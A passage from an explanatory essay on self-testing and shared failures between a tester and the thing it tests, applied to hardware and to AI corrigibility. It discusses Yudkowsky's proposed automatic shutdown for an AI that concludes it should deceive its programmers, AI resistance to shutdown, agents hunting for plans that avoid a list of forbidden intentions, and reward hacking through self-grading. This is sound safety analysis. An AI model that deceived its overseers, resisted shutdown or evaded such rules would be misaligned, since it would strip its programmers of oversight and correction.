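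Another critic, in the 2025 discussion *why corrigibility is hard and important iabied resources*, objected to Arbital's related claim that once an AI understands that it runs on a computer and cannot act after a shutdown, it will by default look for ways to prevent one. The critic thought that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, already understood this, and asked sarcastically whether anyone expected it to hack into Anthropic to avoid being retired. This is a reasonable challenge to Arbital's account of when resistance should begin. It is less relevant to the problem of hidden flaws, since an AI that never resists a shutdown can still be wrong about its own reliability.

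### Limits of the outside tester

When an agent and its programmers each think the other is mistaken, they are like two units that each report the other as faulty. Their verdicts alone are not enough to tell who is right. Corrigibility breaks the tie by having the agent defer, which makes sense as long as the programmers are more likely to be right. But the system still depends on a trusted core, which is now the programmers' judgement, outside the system. The designers of STAR trusted its test-and-repair processor in much the same way.

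An outside tester is also physical and can break or make mistakes. But as with the technician's voltmeter, a false pass usually takes two separate faults, one in the system and one in the tester. This advantage disappears if both have the same flaw. A second chip of the same design may repeat the first one's mistake, and a programmer who misunderstood what an AI was for may approve an AI with the same misunderstanding.

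One could add a tester for the outside tester, then a tester for that one, and so on without end. A ring avoids this because every unit has another to test it, but the ring as a whole is still testing itself. Preparata and colleagues note that if every test in a ring passes, either no unit is faulty or all of them are. Only the assumption that at most *t* units are faulty rules out the second case, and no test inside the ring can confirm that assumption. The designer has to get *t* from elsewhere, such as the failure records of similar machines.

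External equipment may also detect fewer faults than a built-in test. Suppose a built-in test detects 95 per cent of faults when its own circuits work, but one fault in ten makes it report a pass. It misses that tenth and 5 per cent of the rest, or 14.5 per cent in total. Suppose external equipment never fails together with the chip but can detect only 80 per cent of faults from the pins. It misses 20 per cent, so the built-in test is better. The external test is better only if more than about 16 per cent of faults make the built-in test report a pass.

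Using both tests would leave only about 3 per cent of faults undetected if they missed faults independently. They may miss some of the same faults, though, because some defects appear only when a chip is hot or under heavy load. A built-in test that runs at light load and an external test on a cool bench would both miss those defects.

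## The view that the response must be fixed in advance

Detecting a fault does little good if the system can then find a reason to ignore it. If a chip's own reasoning decides what to do about a failed test, the fault may distort that decision too. One remedy is to fix the response in advance, while the system is probably still sound, and not let the system reconsider. The STAR computer did this by cutting the power to any unit that failed twice. In a series of blog posts in October 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the same idea to reasoning.

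### Corrupted hardware

The hardware in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* is the human brain. Yudkowsky suggests that people evolved to seize power while sincerely believing that they were doing it for the good of the group. Revolutionaries believe they are better than the corrupt rulers they replace, and then power corrupts them too. They don't plan this, but ancestors who behaved this way left more descendants. Seizing power will therefore sometimes seem right to people whether or not it is, so the fact that it seems right is weak evidence that it is. Yudkowsky calls this running on "corrupted hardware".

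If he is right, this is a design fault, because every human brain has it. Asking other people still helps, since their bias favours them rather than you.

His remedy is a rule that forbids the suspect behaviour even when it seems justified. Under one such rule, for the sake of their tribe, people must never cheat to gain power, even when cheating would benefit the tribe. This sounds contradictory, but he thinks people who judge each opportunity to seize power on its merits will do more harm than people who never allow themselves to seize it. The right rule depends on the direction of the bias. Creatures that overestimated the harm of helping themselves would need the opposite rule, or they might refuse to breathe to avoid using up someone else's oxygen.

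Yudkowsky did not think that every machine would need such rules. He regarded the tendency to be corrupted by power as a biological adaptation, so he did not expect it to appear by itself in a well-designed AI. But an unfinished AI could have faults of its own, which he discussed later that month.

### An automatic shutdown

Yudkowsky's *Ethical Injunctions* describes an AI that can rewrite its own code while programmers are still working on its goals. If the programmers have made a mistake in those goals, the AI may have a reason to hide it, because they would change the goals if they knew. Programmers who learned that the AI had decided to deceive them would conclude that something had probably gone wrong. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to draw the same conclusion about itself. If it decided that it should fool its programmers, it would carry out a controlled shutdown instead.

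Under this proposal, nobody would have to notice the problem or press a button. This makes it different from what Thornley and others call the shutdown problem, which is how to design a competent agent that shuts down when someone presses a button and doesn't try to prevent or cause the press.

Some invented numbers show why the rule might make sense. Suppose that one system in a thousand is corrupted. A corrupted system concludes half the time that it should deceive its programmers, and a sound one does so once in 100,000. Among ten million systems, 10,000 are corrupted, and 5,000 of those reach the conclusion. About 100 of the sound ones reach it too. The probability that a system is corrupted, given that it has reached this conclusion, is therefore

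5,000 / (5,000 + 100),

or about 98 per cent.

The rule amounts to a self-test with a very small self-model, which predicts that a sound system will almost never reach this conclusion. It can detect a fault without locating it or identifying its cause. Its coverage is only 50 per cent, though, because the other 5,000 corrupted systems never reach the conclusion and keep running.

The rule works only for conclusions that sound systems hardly ever reach. If a sound system concluded once in a thousand times that it should deceive its programmers, nearly 10,000 sound systems would shut down along with the 5,000 corrupted ones, and about two-thirds of the shutdowns would be false alarms.

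### Redoing the calculation

Yudkowsky himself raises the obvious objection that a reasoner who knows about corruption can include it in the calculation and act on the result. The system in the example could work out the 98 per cent figure when it needed to, so it seems not to need a fixed rule.

He replies, "Who says that meta-reasoning is immune from corruption?" If a fault changed the system's stored figure for the share of systems that are corrupted from one in a thousand to one in a billion, the system would put the probability of its own corruption at 0.005 per cent and go ahead. Or the system might do the sum correctly and carry on anyway. If a fault has replaced its goals, shutting down would prevent it from achieving the new ones, and it has no reason to stop just because its makers would call it corrupted. Yudkowsky expected that an AI in that state would probably decide against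 a shutdown if it stopped to evaluate one, so he wanted the shutdown to happen without another evaluation.

The sum is the same whenever the system does it, but the system may not be in the same condition. It is 99.9 per cent likely to be sound before the suspect conclusion appears and only 2 per cent likely to be sound afterwards.

Recalculating wouldn't help the sound systems either. A sound system that redid the sum correctly would get 98 per cent and shut down, just as the rule requires, so only corrupted systems would behave differently. Recalculating can improve on the rule only if a sound system has further information about its own condition that a corrupted system can't easily produce by mistake.

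Yudkowsky's second argument for fixed rules concerns losses that the reasoner's model leaves out. He later gave the example of a black box whose verdicts people could overrule. They would be right nine times out of ten, but the tenth time would do a hundred times as much damage. If each success is worth 1, overruling the box is worth

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1

on average. Someone who had overruled it five times without trouble would probably think the policy was working.

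He also observes that people who believe they have outgrown their ethical rules always seem to want looser ones. If they were only correcting mistakes in the rules, some should end up with stricter ones. This is his impression of the people who argued with him, and he offers no count, but a self-serving bias would be expected to produce this pattern.

The philosopher Catherine Rioux (2022) defends a similar policy for ordinary self-control in *A Higher-Order Approach to Diachronic Continence*. She discusses Liam, who has resolved not to drink at a friend's wedding because he is running a marathon two days later. At the wedding, he discovers how good it would be to celebrate with his friends and judges that he should drink after all. Rioux supposes that his judgement fits everything he now knows about the party and the race. But Liam also knows that committed runners often misjudge how much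 to drink at such events and regret it later, and he can't tell whether he is misjudging now.

Rioux compares Liam to Julia, who takes a drug that usually impairs people's arithmetic without their noticing, then works out that she owes a friend $60. The drug hasn't affected her, and her answer is correct, but she isn't entitled to rely on it. Ideally, Liam would change his mind about drinking, but Rioux argues that even if he doesn't, keeping his resolution is more rational than breaking it. By the same reasoning, the hundred sound systems that shut down are responding sensibly to what they know, even if deceiving the programmers would have been for the best.

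### A shutdown on the suspect machine

Faults can also affect the system that carries out Yudkowsky's rule. One commenter pointed out that a controlled shutdown relies on software, which people should presume corrupted by that stage unless they are very sure of their correctness proofs. The commenter preferred an uncontrolled shutdown, such as pulling the plug or taking an axe to the processor. Another commenter guessed that Yudkowsky had wanted a controlled shutdown because an AI might be running infrastructure on which many lives depended, and would need to hand it over in an orderly way. But an orderly handover takes more software and more time than cutting the power, which gives a fault more opportunities to interfere.

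A reader of *Ethical Injunctions* worried that the AI's further reasoning might run before the shutdown did. This would be a race condition, a programming error in which the outcome depends on which of two processes finishes first. Yudkowsky answered that an AI with the right structure would check its code for this error when it wrote the rule. That is a fair answer if the AI was sound at the time, but it doesn't cover a fault that alters the code afterwards.

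His better reply to the general worry was that the rule could be much simpler than the reasoning it interrupts. An outside observer may be unable to tell where an AI's plans will lead, but the intention to deceive should be recognisable in the AI's own representation of its plans. Once something has recognised that intention, suspending the AI to disk takes no further judgement. The rule is then a small trusted core, though it can still fail, as STAR's power switches can. If a broken trigger keeps one in ten of the 5,000 corrupted systems running, the rule still stops the other 4,500 without relying on their judgement about whether to stop.

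Recognising the intention may be the hardest part. Another commenter observed that people sometimes break their own rules for something more important, but are also very prone to convincing themselves that they aren't really breaking them. A shoplifter may reason that the shop exploits its workers, so the goods never rightfully belonged to it. An AI with a fixed list of forbidden intentions would constantly look for plans that achieved its goals without matching anything on the list. Often it would find an honest plan, as the programmers intended, but a very capable AI might also find a kind of deception that the programmers hadn't thought to list.

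Yudkowsky wrote that he didn't yet know the mathematics of a goal system that would keep such a rule while rewriting itself, and that for now it was "only a dream". He intended the rule only for an unfinished AI, which would need to know that it was unfinished and could discard the rule once it was finished.

### Rules that misfire

A rule without exceptions will sometimes forbid the right action. Yudkowsky proposes that nobody should ever murder an innocent person who has helped them, because a mistake in the reasoning is far more likely than a real exception. He then describes a possible exception. During the Second World War, Knut Haukelid and three others boarded a Norwegian ferry to sink its cargo of heavy water, which Germany needed for its atomic research. A watchman discovered them, believed their story that they were escaping the Gestapo, and let them stay. Haukelid thought about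 warning him but decided it might endanger the mission. Eighteen people died when the ferry sank. Yudkowsky thinks Germany very likely wouldn't have built a bomb anyway, but he can't bring himself to condemn Haukelid.

A commenter brought up Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a computer's warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. The commenter was glad that Petrov had never read Yudkowsky's advice. Petrov's case is a problem for fixed rules because the warning system itself was faulty, and an automatic response would have relied on it. Yudkowsky agreed that Petrov had done the right thing and that the written policy was stupid. But he doubted that anyone would want the Soviet Union to have an explicit policy of letting officers ignore orders in a nuclear war whenever they thought it was a good idea.

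The economist Robin Hanson asked which rules deserve this protection, since a society might want to include "Never question our noble leader". He added that many Christians learn not to trust their own doubts about God's plan. Yudkowsky replied that such caution would make sense if people had a long history of defying the plan with disastrous results, but they didn't. A rule that nobody may reconsider could itself be the corrupted part. Yudkowsky told another commenter that his own rules didn't forbid their own reconsideration, and that doing so would go much too far. The timing matters, though, and he warns people not to wait until they are really tempted before asking whether they have become wiser than their ethics. Similarly, engineers can revise a shutdown rule during maintenance, when nothing has triggered it, and still not let the system revise it after it has been triggered.

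### An error that nobody has detected

The philosopher Eno Agolli thinks automatic responses can go wrong more systematically. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) describes an AI agent that examines a software library and correctly concludes, by sound reasoning, that the library has a security flaw. A reviewer with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one are usually defective. The reviewer doesn't identify a specific mistake, and in this case there isn't one. The part of the agent that judges its own reasoning accepts the warning, but the agent still believes its conclusion.

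Philosophers call this state epistemic akrasia, which means holding a belief while also believing that it's unjustified. A designer could prevent it with what Agolli calls a veto, a rule that the agent must withdraw any conclusion that fails its self-assessment. A veto is milder than Yudkowsky's shutdown, but in both cases a sign of malfunction automatically overrides the reasoning it casts doubt on.

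The reviewer's warning is higher-order evidence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2022) defines as evidence about a believer's rational capacities, performance or evidential situation. The warning is evidence about the agent's own reasoning, while the source code is evidence about the library. Some philosophers think that a misleading warning of this kind removes the justification for the belief. Others think that the agent should reject the warning, or that the agent can be justified in keeping both the belief and the doubt.

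Maria Lasonen-Aarnio's *Dispositional Evaluations and Defeat* gives an example of a misleading warning. Lobelia is passing the time in a mountain hut by working through real forensic cases, and she correctly identifies a culprit. A doctor friend then tells her, mistakenly, that the altitude has starved her brain of oxygen, a condition that impairs reasoning while making it seem perfectly fine. Lobelia keeps her belief. Lasonen-Aarnio allows that Lobelia may still know who did it, but thinks she is open to criticism because she has shown a bad disposition. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way across many situations, and someone who tends to ignore such warnings will do badly in the more usual cases where the warning is right.

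The ideal disposition would be to give up a belief when the warning is accurate and keep it when the warning is misleading. Lasonen-Aarnio argues that people can't normally have this disposition. In a passage that Agolli quotes, she considers climbers who double-check their equipment. To check only when they had made a mistake, they would have to be sensitive to a mistake they had failed to notice. They can't be, so the best they can do is check every time.

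If this argument holds for machines, it is the strongest defence of the veto. An agent that can't tell good warnings from bad ones has to obey them all or ignore them all, and when most warnings are right, obeying them all works better. The argument would also support Yudkowsky's shutdown, because a sound system would lack the extra information that could make recalculating worthwhile.

### What language models contain and what they report

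Agolli replies that one part of a machine may respond to an error that another part can't report. His evidence comes from language models. He describes results from Orgad and colleagues (2025), who trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal states whether its answer was right. They also asked the model whether its answer was true. For one model on one set of questions, the classifier scored 0.85 and the model's own assessment scored 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.85 means that the classifier rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 85 per cent of the time.

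A model does not necessarily use the information that a classifier can extract from it. Orgad and colleagues found that a model may encode the right answer and still consistently give a wrong one. Agolli therefore also cites Kumaran and colleagues (2025), who measured a model's confidence by the probability it assigned to the words of its answer. When given contrary advice, the model readily changed its answer if its confidence was below a certain level, but its resistance rose abruptly above that level. Models' reports about their own states seem much less dependable. When Lindsey (2025) inserted representations of known concepts into models' internal states and asked the models about them, the most capable models succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials under the best conditions.

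Agolli acknowledges that the studies measured whether answers were correct, while a warning about reasoning concerns whether the reasoning was sound, and bad reasoning can lead to a true answer. The classifiers also worked poorly when Orgad and colleagues applied them to a different set of questions. No study has shown that, after a credible warning, a model uses a signal of sound reasoning that its self-assessment can't use. Agolli suggests testing for this by changing the internal signal while keeping the warning the same. If he is right, the model will keep different conclusions, but its judgement of them will stay the same.

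### A veto that makes an agent worse

Agolli calculates what would follow if such a signal existed. He imagines 1,000 conclusions, each with a warning, of which 900 were reached by defective reasoning and 100 by sound reasoning. Keeping a soundly reasoned conclusion earns one point, keeping a defectively reasoned one loses one point, and giving up either kind scores zero.

An agent with no other information should obey every warning, which scores 0, because ignoring them all scores 100 − 900 = −800. If the agent also has an internal signal that is present in 95 per cent of the sound cases and 5 per cent of the defective ones, it can keep only the conclusions with that signal. It then keeps 95 sound ones and 45 defective ones, and scores 95 − 45 = 50.

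The agent also has a self-assessment, which can't use the signal but has its own fallible check. The self-assessment approves conclusions that pass this check and rejects the rest.

| Internal signal | Self-assessment's check | Sound reasoning | Defective reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Favourable | 38 | 1 |
| Present | Unfavourable | 57 | 44 |
| Absent | Favourable | 2 | 19 |
| Absent | Unfavourable | 3 | 836 |

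A veto makes a difference only when the agent would keep a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects. Those are the 101 cases in the second row, and the self-assessment is wrong in 57 of them. A veto would therefore lower the agent's score from 50 to 37, even though the self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases overall. The errors are concentrated in that row because the agent keeps only conclusions with the signal, and the signal usually accompanies sound reasoning.

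The self-assessment's objections are still useful. Of the conclusions the agent keeps, 44 of the 101 that the self-assessment rejects are defective, compared with one of the 39 it approves. Suppose the agent also reports its conclusions to others, and reports are scored the same way. Reporting the 101 disputed conclusions unchecked would earn 57 − 44 = 13 points. If the agent can have each one verified first for a deduction of 0.2 points, and withholds the defective ones, it earns 57 − 20.2 = 36.8. Verifying the other 39 would lose more points than it saved. The agent therefore does best if it keeps believing the disputed conclusions and has them checked before it reports them.

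Agolli calls his alternative to the veto Comparative Authority. Under this view, a negative self-assessment always justifies a closer look, but it should force the agent to withdraw a conclusion only if there is evidence that this improves the agent's judgement when the two disagree. He also wants designers to give the self-assessment access to the internal signal, while keeping its own checks separate.

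The disagreement alone doesn't show which side is wrong. In Agolli's contrasting example, an auditing agent sees two entries with the same identifier and concludes that a company paid an invoice twice, although identifiers in that ledger aren't unique. The agent's self-assessment correctly contradicts this conclusion, but the agent ignores the assessment. From outside, this looks just like the security flaw case, but here the agent should abandon its conclusion.

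It is also unsafe to train an agent until its conclusions and self-assessments agree, because training can teach the self-assessment to approve everything. Refitting a robot's self-model to its damaged body has a similar effect. Agolli cites Africa and Ting (2025), who found that when a model's own grades determined its rewards, the grades rose without a matching gain in accuracy. Automatic deference can also do harm. Jie Huang and colleagues (2024) found that models reviewing their answers without outside feedback changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

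### When to trust the signal

Agolli and Yudkowsky disagree less than they seem to, because their cases differ in what a mistake costs. Agolli gives a general condition for keeping a conclusion despite a warning. Let *π* be the share of warned conclusions that are sound, *v* the value of keeping a sound one, and *w* the cost of keeping a defective one. Keeping those with the signal beats giving them all up only if the signal is more than

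(1 − *π*)*w* / (*πv*)

times as likely in sound cases as in defective ones. In his example, *π* is 10 per cent and *v* equals *w*, so the signal has to be more than 9 times as likely. It is 19 times as likely, and the agent is right to rely on it.

In the deception example, only 100 of the 5,100 systems that reach the conclusion are sound. Even if a wrongful deception did no more harm than a justified one did good, the signal would have to be more than 50 times as likely in sound systems as in unsound ones to justify acting on the conclusion. If the harm were a thousand times greater, the figure would be 50,000. Agolli's signal falls far short of both, so an automatic shutdown is the better policy in this case. Agolli allows a negative self-assessment more authority over actions than over beliefs, and accepts that it can be a decisive reason to postpone something irreversible.

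The signal can also fail along with the reasoning it is meant to confirm. Agolli requires independent evidence that the signal is reliable, and his figure of 5 per cent already includes ordinary false signals. But whatever makes the reasoning defective may sometimes also force the signal on, as a stuck wire can hold a tester at "match". If this happened in just 6 per cent of the defective cases, the agent would keep about 96 defective conclusions and 95 sound ones, and would do slightly better to obey every warning.

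## What a passed self-test shows

Agolli's agent could rely on its internal signal until the signal began to fail in the same cases as the reasoning it was meant to confirm. A passed self-test has the same weakness, and a short calculation shows how useful it still is.

Let *p* be the probability, before any test, that the tested part has a fault. Let *d* be the test's coverage, the share of faults it detects when the tester works. Let *c*, the shared-failure share, be the probability that a fault in the tested part also makes the tester report a pass. A fault can then escape in two ways. With probability *c*, it forces a pass. Otherwise the tester works normally and misses the fault with probability 1 − *d*. Given a fault, the chance of a false pass is therefore

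*m* = *c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *d*).

If sound systems always pass, they make up a share 1 − *p* of all systems, and faulty systems that pass make up a share *pm*. The probability of a fault after a pass is

*pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*).

In the table, *p* is 1 per cent and *d* is 95 per cent. The last column assumes that each repeat has an independent chance of catching any fault that leaves the tester working.

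| *c* | False passes among faulty systems (*m*) | Risk of a fault after one pass | Lowest risk after many passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.05% | close to 0 |
| 0.2 | 24% | 0.24% | 0.20% |
| 0.5 | 52.5% | 0.53% | 0.50% |
| 0.9 | 90.5% | 0.91% | 0.90% |
| 1 | 100% | 1% | 1% |

When *c* is zero, a pass cuts the risk to about a twentieth of what it was. When *c* is 0.2, a pass still cuts it to about a quarter. The strong conclusion, that a pass is no evidence at all, holds only when *c* is 1, so that every fault forces a pass and the risk stays at 1 per cent. (A test with no coverage would also be worthless, but that would be true on any hardware.) Hundreds of Alibaba's defective processors failed tests that they ran on themselves, so *c* is below 1 for at least some real machines.

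An engineer who doesn't know *c* can still estimate how likely a faulty system is to pass. Suppose she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that every fault forces a pass, and an 80 per cent chance that none does. A faulty system then passes with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 24 per cent, the same as if she knew that *c* was 0.2. A pass would give her no evidence only if she were certain that every fault forces a pass.

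False alarms change these figures only slightly unless they are common, but they can make a pass evidence of a fault. If sound systems fail the test 5 per cent of the time and every fault forces a pass, faulty systems pass more often than sound ones. A pass then raises the probability of a fault from 1 per cent to about 1.05 per cent, and a long run of passes raises it further.

### Running the test again

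With *c* at 0.2, a second pass lowers the risk from 0.24 to about 0.204 per cent, and further passes can never bring it below about 0.202 per cent. After *n* passes, the chance that a faulty system would have passed every time is

*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *d*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The second term shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, but the first does not change. Here *c* must mean the share of faults that force a pass every time, which excludes brief disturbances that affect only a single run.

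The figure of 0.202 per cent is a best case. If a test never heats the chip enough to trigger a defect, every repeat will miss that defect, and the risk will stay at 0.24 per cent. An engineer who treated five passes as independent evidence would multiply the odds of a fault by 0.24 for each pass and put the risk at about one in 124,000, when it is really about one in 500.

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein illustrates this mistake with someone who is unsure when a train leaves and checks by picturing a page of the timetable. If the remembered page is no more reliable than the remembered time, he says, this is like buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. A second copy could reveal a smudged digit in the first, but it would contain the same reporting mistakes, just as chips built to the same design share its faults.

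### Why a failed test is stronger evidence

If sound systems always pass, a fail proves that there is a fault, but in practice a broken tester can also fail a part that works. Suppose that, in one machine in a thousand, the tester has broken by itself and always reports a fail. Among a million machines, 10,000 have a fault in the tested part, and with *c* at 0.2 their testers catch 7,600 of them. Of the other 990,000, 990 have a broken tester. That makes 8,590 fails, and the tested part is faulty in 88 per cent of them.

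All 8,590 machines have a fault, though, because the tester is part of the machine. An engineer who replaces only the tested part will be wrong about one time in nine, but will never remove a sound machine by withdrawing the whole thing. Alibaba's false alarms about damaged data, for example, came from a defective processor.

A fail is stronger evidence than a pass because sound systems seldom fail, while faulty ones often pass. A pass lowered the risk of a fault from 1 per cent to 0.24 per cent, but a fail would have raised it to 100 per cent. Where sound systems often fail, a fail is weak evidence too, which is why Agolli would not let every negative self-assessment overrule an agent's conclusion. A temporary disturbance can also make a sound machine fail once, so it's sensible to repeat a failed test before scrapping anything.

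### Epistemic circularity

The calculation takes *p*, *d* and *c* as given, but a system has to learn them somehow. If it learns them through the tester whose reliability is in doubt, the calculation seems to assume what it should establish. Philosophers have debated this problem for human faculties. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, the 18th-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought that using reason to show that reason is reliable was as ridiculous as asking a man whether he is honest. A liar will say yes just as an honest man will, so in the terms used here *m* is 1.

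Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asks how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable. You look out of the kitchen window and believe there is a goldfinch outside. I look too and find that you are right. After many such checks, I find that 97 per cent of beliefs based on the senses are true. But I have used my senses to check yours. A camera would not avoid this, because somebody has to look at the photograph.

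The argument isn't logically circular, since "perception is reliable" is not one of its premises, but nobody would accept those premises without already trusting perception in practice. Alston calls this epistemic circularity and argues that it does less harm than people suppose. If seeing a goldfinch can justify your belief in the goldfinch without further proof, then enough such beliefs can justify the conclusion that perception is reliable. Requiring you to justify your trust in perception first would start an endless regress, because whatever you offered in support would need support of its own. Alston sees no reason to impose the demand at the first step if it has to stop somewhere.

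He does find that an epistemically circular argument can't convince a person who really doubts the senses, because that person will reject the premises. It also can't give what he calls "full reflective assurance", in which every belief used in the argument has itself been shown to be justified. He compares showing that a belief is justified to tying it down with a rope. You can tie down any belief, but you can't also tie down every rope you use, because each one needs another rope to hold it.

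A machine with a good tester could likewise be justified in concluding that it was sound, yet be unable to prove it to anyone who distrusted the tester. But the same defence is available to a machine with a bad tester. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy relates, Alston later acknowledged that it also works for crystal balls. If gazing into one is reliable, its record will show that it is reliable. The argument therefore doesn't help people separate good sources from bad ones, which is what they want when they ask whether to trust a source.

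The goldfinch checks do have one advantage over a crystal ball that certifies itself. Each check could have revealed an error, and in Alston's example 3 per cent of them did.

### Bootstrapping

Jonathan Vogel's 2000 example of a fuel gauge removes that advantage. Roxanne's gauge is reliable, but she has never checked it. Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* describes her as having no justification for believing either that it is reliable or that it isn't. One morning the gauge reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full. She also believes, correctly, that the gauge reads "full", and concludes that it was right this time. She does the same on many other days and infers from the gauge's perfect record that it is reliable.

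Vogel called this procedure bootstrapping and used it against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Every step Roxanne takes is reliable, since she reads the dial correctly, the gauge is accurate, and generalising from many cases is a good method. Reliabilism therefore seems to imply that she has learned something about her gauge, when she plainly has not. Her investigation could not have gone against the gauge, which fits the phrase "No-Lose Epistemology" in Titelbaum's subtitle.

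The formula's result matches common sense. Roxanne would find a match every time if the needle were stuck at "full", so her test has no coverage and *m* is 1. Even a million readings would not change the probability that the gauge is faulty. In *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*, Briesen mentions the obvious remedy of checking the gauge against a dipstick in the tank.

Without a dipstick, Roxanne could still do better than bootstrapping by reading the gauge twice within a minute while the car was parked. If it read "full" and then "empty", something would be wrong. This would be a real self-test, even though it uses only the gauge, because the two readings could disagree. The philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested that the alternative to reliable eyesight is eyesight that goes wrong at random. People would probably notice that, because it would give them many inconsistent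 beliefs. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that their eyesight might be systematically unreliable, and then they would go on trusting it. Google's processor was systematically unreliable at encryption, so its round trips always came out right.

The same distinction explains when a witness's own testimony helps us judge that witness. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* condemns foolish and dogmatic bootstrapping but argues that rich testimony, critically examined, can provide a harmless kind. Asking "Are you honest?" is useless, as Reid observed, but a long cross-examination gives a liar many chances to contradict himself. A liar with a 3 per cent chance of doing so on each of 100 independent points would get through all of them only about one time in twenty, although one who had learned a consistent false story would get through every time.

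### Where trust in the tester comes from

The philosopher Stewart Cohen thinks the trouble goes beyond reliabilism. Any theory that lets you gain knowledge from a source before you know that the source is reliable will also let you use its output to certify its reliability. Cohen calls this the problem of easy knowledge. He considers a principle that rules out such theories: a source can give you knowledge only if you know that it is reliable.

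This isn't quite enough, because you might claim to learn both things together. A stricter version requires you to know first that the source is reliable. But to find that out, you would have to know that some of its results were true, which means using either the same source or another one that needs the same guarantee. Your sources are limited, so you eventually come back to one you have already used. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the choice is between knowledge that looks too easy and knowledge that looks impossible, and most philosophers prefer the first.

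The choice is less strict when the engineer works with probabilities. She didn't need to know that her tester was reliable, because she could still learn something from a pass while giving the worst case a one in five chance. But she needed some basis for that estimate beyond a run of passes.

David Christensen's principle of Independence, from his work on disagreement, says that when someone disagrees with you, you should judge how far to trust them without relying on the reasoning behind your disputed belief. Otherwise you could dismiss any critic for reaching the wrong answer. For a self-test, this means that the value of *c* used to interpret a pass must not come from the tester that reported the pass. A fault that forces a pass might also set the stored value of *c* to zero, and the system would then assign the most confidence to a pass when it was broken.

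It is harder to say how much a system should set aside when it detects a possible fault. A chip with a suspect multiplier can avoid multiplying, but a mind that doubts its reasoning in general would have to set aside everything, including its reasons for doubt.

Some philosophers conclude that an inquiry has to leave some things unquestioned. In his last notebooks, Wittgenstein compares these to hinges, which must stay put for a door to turn. Crispin Wright argues that people are entitled to take the reliability of their senses for granted without evidence, because refusing would paralyse thought. Duncan Pritchard objects that this seems to show only that the assumption is practical, not that it is true. A trusted core has much the same role in a machine. An engineer may need to assume that the core works before she can do any testing, but that doesn't make it any less likely to fail.

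### Examining a mind with itself

Yudkowsky's *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008) argues against exempting anything from examination. He asks whether he should trust his brain and answers, "Obviously not; it doesn't always work." So he examines how well it works, on which problems, and what errors its evolution suggests it is likely to make. He has to use his brain for this, because even if he handed the question to a computer program, he would still be using his brain to decide to trust the program. He thinks this is very different from declaring an assumption beyond question, since he is willing to change any principle that fails his examination.

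Yudkowsky doesn't accept every circular argument. Suppose a sheet of paper has two claims written on it, that everything on the sheet is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. The sheet supports itself, but nothing about helium influenced what was written there. Yudkowsky wants an account of how a belief could have come to match the world, and the sheet has none. He also points out that any reason to doubt a book's trustworthiness is equally a reason to doubt the book's assurance that it is trustworthy. In the same way, a reason to think that a tester is broken is also a reason to discount the passes it reports.

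Self-examination does sometimes find deep errors. Yudkowsky observes that people who lose their religion are still believers when they notice that their prayers go unanswered. They don't become neutral before looking at the evidence. Some contributors to LessWrong go further and argue that any coherent circular argument is slight evidence for its conclusion, because working through it might have exposed a contradiction. Others reply that circular arguments in general can't count for much, because anyone can construct one for any claim. The two sides mostly have different kinds of circular argument in mind. "The book is true because it says so" could hardly have failed, whereas a detailed theory of the world has many places where it might fail.

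The hardest case for Yudkowsky is his own example of beings who believe that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. When someone asks why they keep using a rule that has always failed, they answer that it has never worked before. By their own standards this is an excellent reason, so they will pass every review they conduct. Yudkowsky replies that natural selection would quickly have eliminated such minds. This is a good reason to think that human minds are not like that, but it relies on a test by the outside world rather than on the minds' own review.

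His main argument, that a mind has only itself to work with, also applies less to machines than to people, because an engineer can connect a second computer to test the first. Self-examination is reasonable for a mind with no alternative, but that doesn't justify skipping an outside test when one is available.

### Measuring the shared-failure share

Even a very large number of self-tests is not enough to work out *c*. If there are no false alarms, the share of machines that fail the test is *pd*(1 − *c*), because a machine fails only if it has a fault, the fault leaves the tester working and the test covers the fault. Suppose that *d* is 95 per cent and that 0.76 per cent of a company's machines fail. At least three quite different fleets would produce that failure rate.

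| Machines with a fault (*p*) | *c* | Machines that fail | Faulty machines in every 10,000 that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0 | 0.76% | 4 |
| 1% | 0.2 | 0.76% | 24 |
| 2% | 0.6 | 0.76% | 125 |

The company's test records would look the same in all three cases, even though the last fleet has about thirty times as many hidden faults as the first. A single machine's record provides even less evidence, because it may contain only passes whatever the value of *c*.

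To tell the fleets apart, somebody has to check for faults without relying on the self-test, as Roxanne could with a dipstick. The company could take 10,000 machines that had passed and examine them with separate equipment. If the equipment caught every fault, it would find about 4, 24 or 125 faulty machines, depending on the fleet. A small sample would not be enough, because a sample of 1,000 from the middle fleet would have about a 9 per cent chance of containing no faulty machines.

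Engineers can also introduce faults on purpose, a method known as fault injection. Suppose they put 1,000 different faults into the tested part, one at a time, and let the machine test itself after each. They then repeat the same tests with a separate tester that the faults can't affect. If the separate tester catches 950 faults and the machine's own tester catches 760, the coverage is 95 per cent and

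*c* = 1 − 760/950 = 0.2.

This figure holds only for the kinds of fault the engineers injected, and it will mislead them if the faults that occur in service are different. They can't inject a design fault that nobody knows about. If the separate tester has the same design as the machine's own tester, both may contain the same mistake and pass the same faulty parts. The calculation would then include those shared failures among the ordinary gaps in coverage, and *c* could come out as zero.

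## How often the tester fails together with what it tests

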